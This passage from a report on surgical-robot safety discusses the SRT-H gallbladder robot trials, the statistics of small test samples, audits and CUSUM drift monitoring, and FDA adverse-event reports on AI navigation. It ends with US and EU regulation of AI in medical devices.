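SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins robot mentioned at the start, is the existing robot most similar to the one in the running example. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on gallbladder removal using pig organs outside the body. One network analyzes the scene and generates an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. A second network turns the instruction into movements.

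According to the *SRT-H* (2025) project page, the team trained the system on about 18,000 demonstrations from more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of them, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting part of the operation. In one video, the clip applier aims at both tubes at once, and a correction redirects it to one. This ability is useful for a misaimed clip, but it might not help with a misidentified duct, because the correcting network could easily make the same mistake.

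Kim and colleagues report that the robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders it hadn't trained on, without human intervention. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes the system as needing "only routine help from humans". Both descriptions may be fair, but the difference matters for a safety case, so a test report should list everything a person did during a run.

The researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, which altered the look of the gallbladder and surrounding tissue. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot performed flawlessly under both changes. The training demonstrations contained nothing like the dye, so this is evidence that the robot tolerates one unfamiliar appearance. It doesn't show whether a gate would stop the robot when it should, because the correct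 response to harmless dye is to continue. Testing that would require adding enough dye to hide the duct and checking whether the robot stopped.

Eight successes also leave a lot of room for failure. With eight cases, the calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure rate p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%.

At 95% confidence, the eight trials rule out only failure rates above 31%. They are too few to tell whether the true rate is near 31% or much lower.

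Even a small failure rate per task matters when an operation has many tasks. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladder operations, divides the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks. If each task had an independent 1% chance of failing irrecoverably, about 16% of operations would include such a failure, and a team would still have about a 25% chance of seeing eight operations in a row without one.

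### Audits and a running test for drift

After a hospital starts using the gate, the system should record every proposal, including the images, the risk estimate, each check's score, the software versions, the gate's and surgeon's decisions, and the patient's outcome. Without the software versions, nobody can tell afterwards whether a run of bad proposals began with an update.

An *audit* is an expert review of a sample of these records. The sample has to be random and include accepted proposals, because reviewing only flags and injuries would not find a wrong duct that everyone missed. The reviewers mark the duct before they see what the gate decided. If they find no wrong duct in 300 random accepted proposals, the rate of such errors is probably below 1%. They also count how many of the refused proposals were fine, which gives the false-alarm rate.

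Audits happen every few months, so the hospital also needs a test that updates with each patient. A common choice is the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM), a running score that rises after an injury and falls slowly otherwise. It starts at S = 0, and after each clip it becomes

S = max(0, S + w),

where w = ln(p₁ / p₀) if the patient was injured and ln[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)] if not. Here p₀ is the expected risk and p₁ is a risk high enough to need action. For the running example, take p₀ = 0.68% and p₁ = 2.08%, the rate at the referral centre. An injury then adds 1.12 and an uneventful clip subtracts 0.014, so it takes about 79 uneventful clips to cancel one injury.

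If the alarm goes off when S reaches 3, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in roughly 3,800 clips. If the risk has tripled, the alarm comes after about 260 clips on average. For a hospital with 500 operations a year, that means a false alarm every seven or eight years and detection in about six months. By then about five patients will have been injured, and the follow-up period of up to 90 days adds to the delay. When patients differ in risk, each patient's estimate can replace p₀, with p₁ raised in proportion.

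The hospital should also monitor measures that don't depend on outcomes, because waiting for five injuries to reveal a problem would harm too many patients. If the gate normally flags 5% of proposals and then flags 8% of the next 500, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error is about one percentage point. The hospital can also track the average risk estimate and the distance between the surgeon's mark and the robot's. A change in any of these measures is enough reason to start an audit, though it doesn't prove that patients are at greater risk. During the audit, the hospital can require the surgeon's approval for every task or turn off the proposals.

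When equipment or software changes, the team should retest the checks without waiting for the drift test to signal a problem. After an update, the team replays stored cases through the old and new versions, then repeats the full test plan, including the reserved changes. A new camera or clip applier also needs new recordings and physical trials. The CUSUM restarts from zero for the new configuration.

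### Stable calibration at two German hospitals

Drift can occur, but it doesn't always. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the records of about 370,000 hospital stays at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany. They trained separate models at each hospital to predict delirium, sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) and acute kidney injury. They then tested the models on data from later years, 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the heart centre. Both periods included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a hospital elsewhere had to switch off a sepsis model after its alerts more than doubled.

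The models overestimated risk at first, so the researchers corrected the predictions with a fitted curve before the comparison. After the correction, calibration error did not clearly rise over the years for any condition at either hospital. AUROC didn't change significantly, and neither did a measure of whether acting on the predictions would do more good than harm.

The detailed results are less reassuring than the average. At the community hospital, the calibration curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the ideal line at higher predicted risks. The share of patients there who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years, so alerts per case of sepsis rose from about seven to about ten. Alerts for the other two conditions also rose there, but stayed about the same at the heart centre. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues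 think the extra alerts probably came from longer patient records, which gave the models more data that could trigger an alert.

A surgical gate could likewise interrupt more and more often while its calibration error stayed steady, and a hospital that tracked only calibration would miss the increase. The study also replayed old records, so no doctor acted on the alerts, and its predictions covered conditions during a whole hospital stay. It shows that some clinical models keep performing well for three or four years, but a model that scores single clips through a camera depends on more equipment that can change.

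### Refused proposals have no outcomes

When the gate refuses a task, nobody can observe how that task would have turned out. For example, if the surgeon takes an X-ray and clips the duct somewhere else, nobody finds out what the original clip would have done.

Suppose the gate accepts 900 of 1,000 proposed clips, and five of the patients who receive them are injured. The hospital's records would be the same whether the 100 refused clips would have injured ten patients or none, so they can't show whether the gate prevents injuries or only blocks safe clips. Based on these outcomes alone, the injury rate without the gate could be anywhere from 0.5% (no injuries among the refused) to 10.5% (all 100 injured).

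Retraining only on accepted clips makes the problem worse. Like the model trained on clips surgeons chose to place, the retrained model has no outcomes for clips that were not placed, but now its earlier version has also helped select the cases. If that version wrongly refused a safe kind of anatomy, there will be no new outcomes to correct the error. Outcomes are also missing when surgeons stop a clip that the gate accepted. The record has to list these clips as stopped, because counting them as uneventful would treat the surgeon's intervention as a success for the gate.

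Some information about refused proposals can still be recovered. Experts can review them to determine whether the duct was the right one, but not how likely an injury was. Surgeons sometimes place a refused clip after checking the anatomy, and those outcomes are informative, but they come from the patients in whom the surgeon saw the least danger. The statistically sound method is to release a random share of borderline proposals, which supplies the known probabilities that inverse probability weighting requires. An ethics committee could accept this only for clips that a surgeon has independently judged safe, so it would never cover the proposals that are most important to refuse, which can be tested only in simulation or on animal tissue.

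### Adverse-event reports on surgical navigation

Manufacturers, hospitals and patients send the FDA reports of malfunctions and injuries, which can reveal problems that a hospital's own monitoring misses. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined these reports for the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. TruDi is relevant here because surgeons act on the position it displays, although it doesn't move instruments or estimate the risk of a task. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points.

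In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. From late 2021 to November 2025 it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured, according to the reports. Most of the injury reports allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. The injuries they describe include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a puncture at the base of the skull, and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Reuters couldn't verify their claims.

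Johnson & Johnson referred questions to Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024. Integra replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event happened, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says in court filings that it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it.

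Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but without the number of operations, the counts don't give a rate. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would be about the same. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports, and other parts of the product may have changed along with the AI. An individual report seldom establishes the cause either, because it may be incomplete, and the FDA doesn't intend such reports to determine causes. Integra is right that the reports don't establish a link, but they don't rule one out either, and a ninefold increase is a good reason to collect data that could show whether a link exists.

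RBC's *Reuters описал опасности ИИ, помогающего хирургам при операциях*, a Russian summary of the investigation, adds that the FDA received at least 1,400 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices on its list of AI-enabled devices. Of these, 115 (about 8%) mentioned problems with software or algorithms. The others may have had nothing to do with AI, or the people reporting may have had no way of knowing whether it was involved. A surgeon who punctures the wrong tissue can see that the displayed position was wrong, but not whether a learned model, a loose sensor or the patient's movement caused the error.

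Injuries can also go unreported. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes research that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events, after the FDA allowed some companies to send "incomplete, inaccurate, and delayed" information. A low count for a surgical robot is therefore weak evidence of safety. Hospitals have had another reporting channel since August 2026, when the US patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A report through any channel will be far more useful if it includes the stored image, scores and software version from the moment of the injury.

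### US and EU rules as of December 2026

In the United States, a manufacturer that changes a cleared device usually needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. The FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

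The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that each plan include a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For the gallbladder robot, a plan might cover retraining the labelling network on images from a new camera, with the test data and pass mark fixed in advance. It wouldn't cover an unplanned change, such as letting the robot clip a second type of duct. The plan is optional and the guidance isn't binding.

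The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent conformity assessment, which a surgical robot does. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article also covers tampering, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to make a model fail.

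Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The version of the patented handover design that locks the surgeon's controls until the robot finishes a step would need a very good justification under the stopping requirement.

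These duties don't apply to surgical robots yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had come into force that month and postponed the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Existing EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

Articles 14 and 15, Section 515C and the FDA's guidance on change plans do not specifically require OOD detection. A manufacturer could use a detector to support its case for resilience under Article 15, or to help surgeons notice anomalies under Article 14. It could also argue that other means satisfy both articles, such as a strict list of approved conditions and a reliable stop control. None of these texts sets a maximum miss rate or a limit on accepted harm, so the manufacturer has to propose the figures and defend them to whoever assesses the device.
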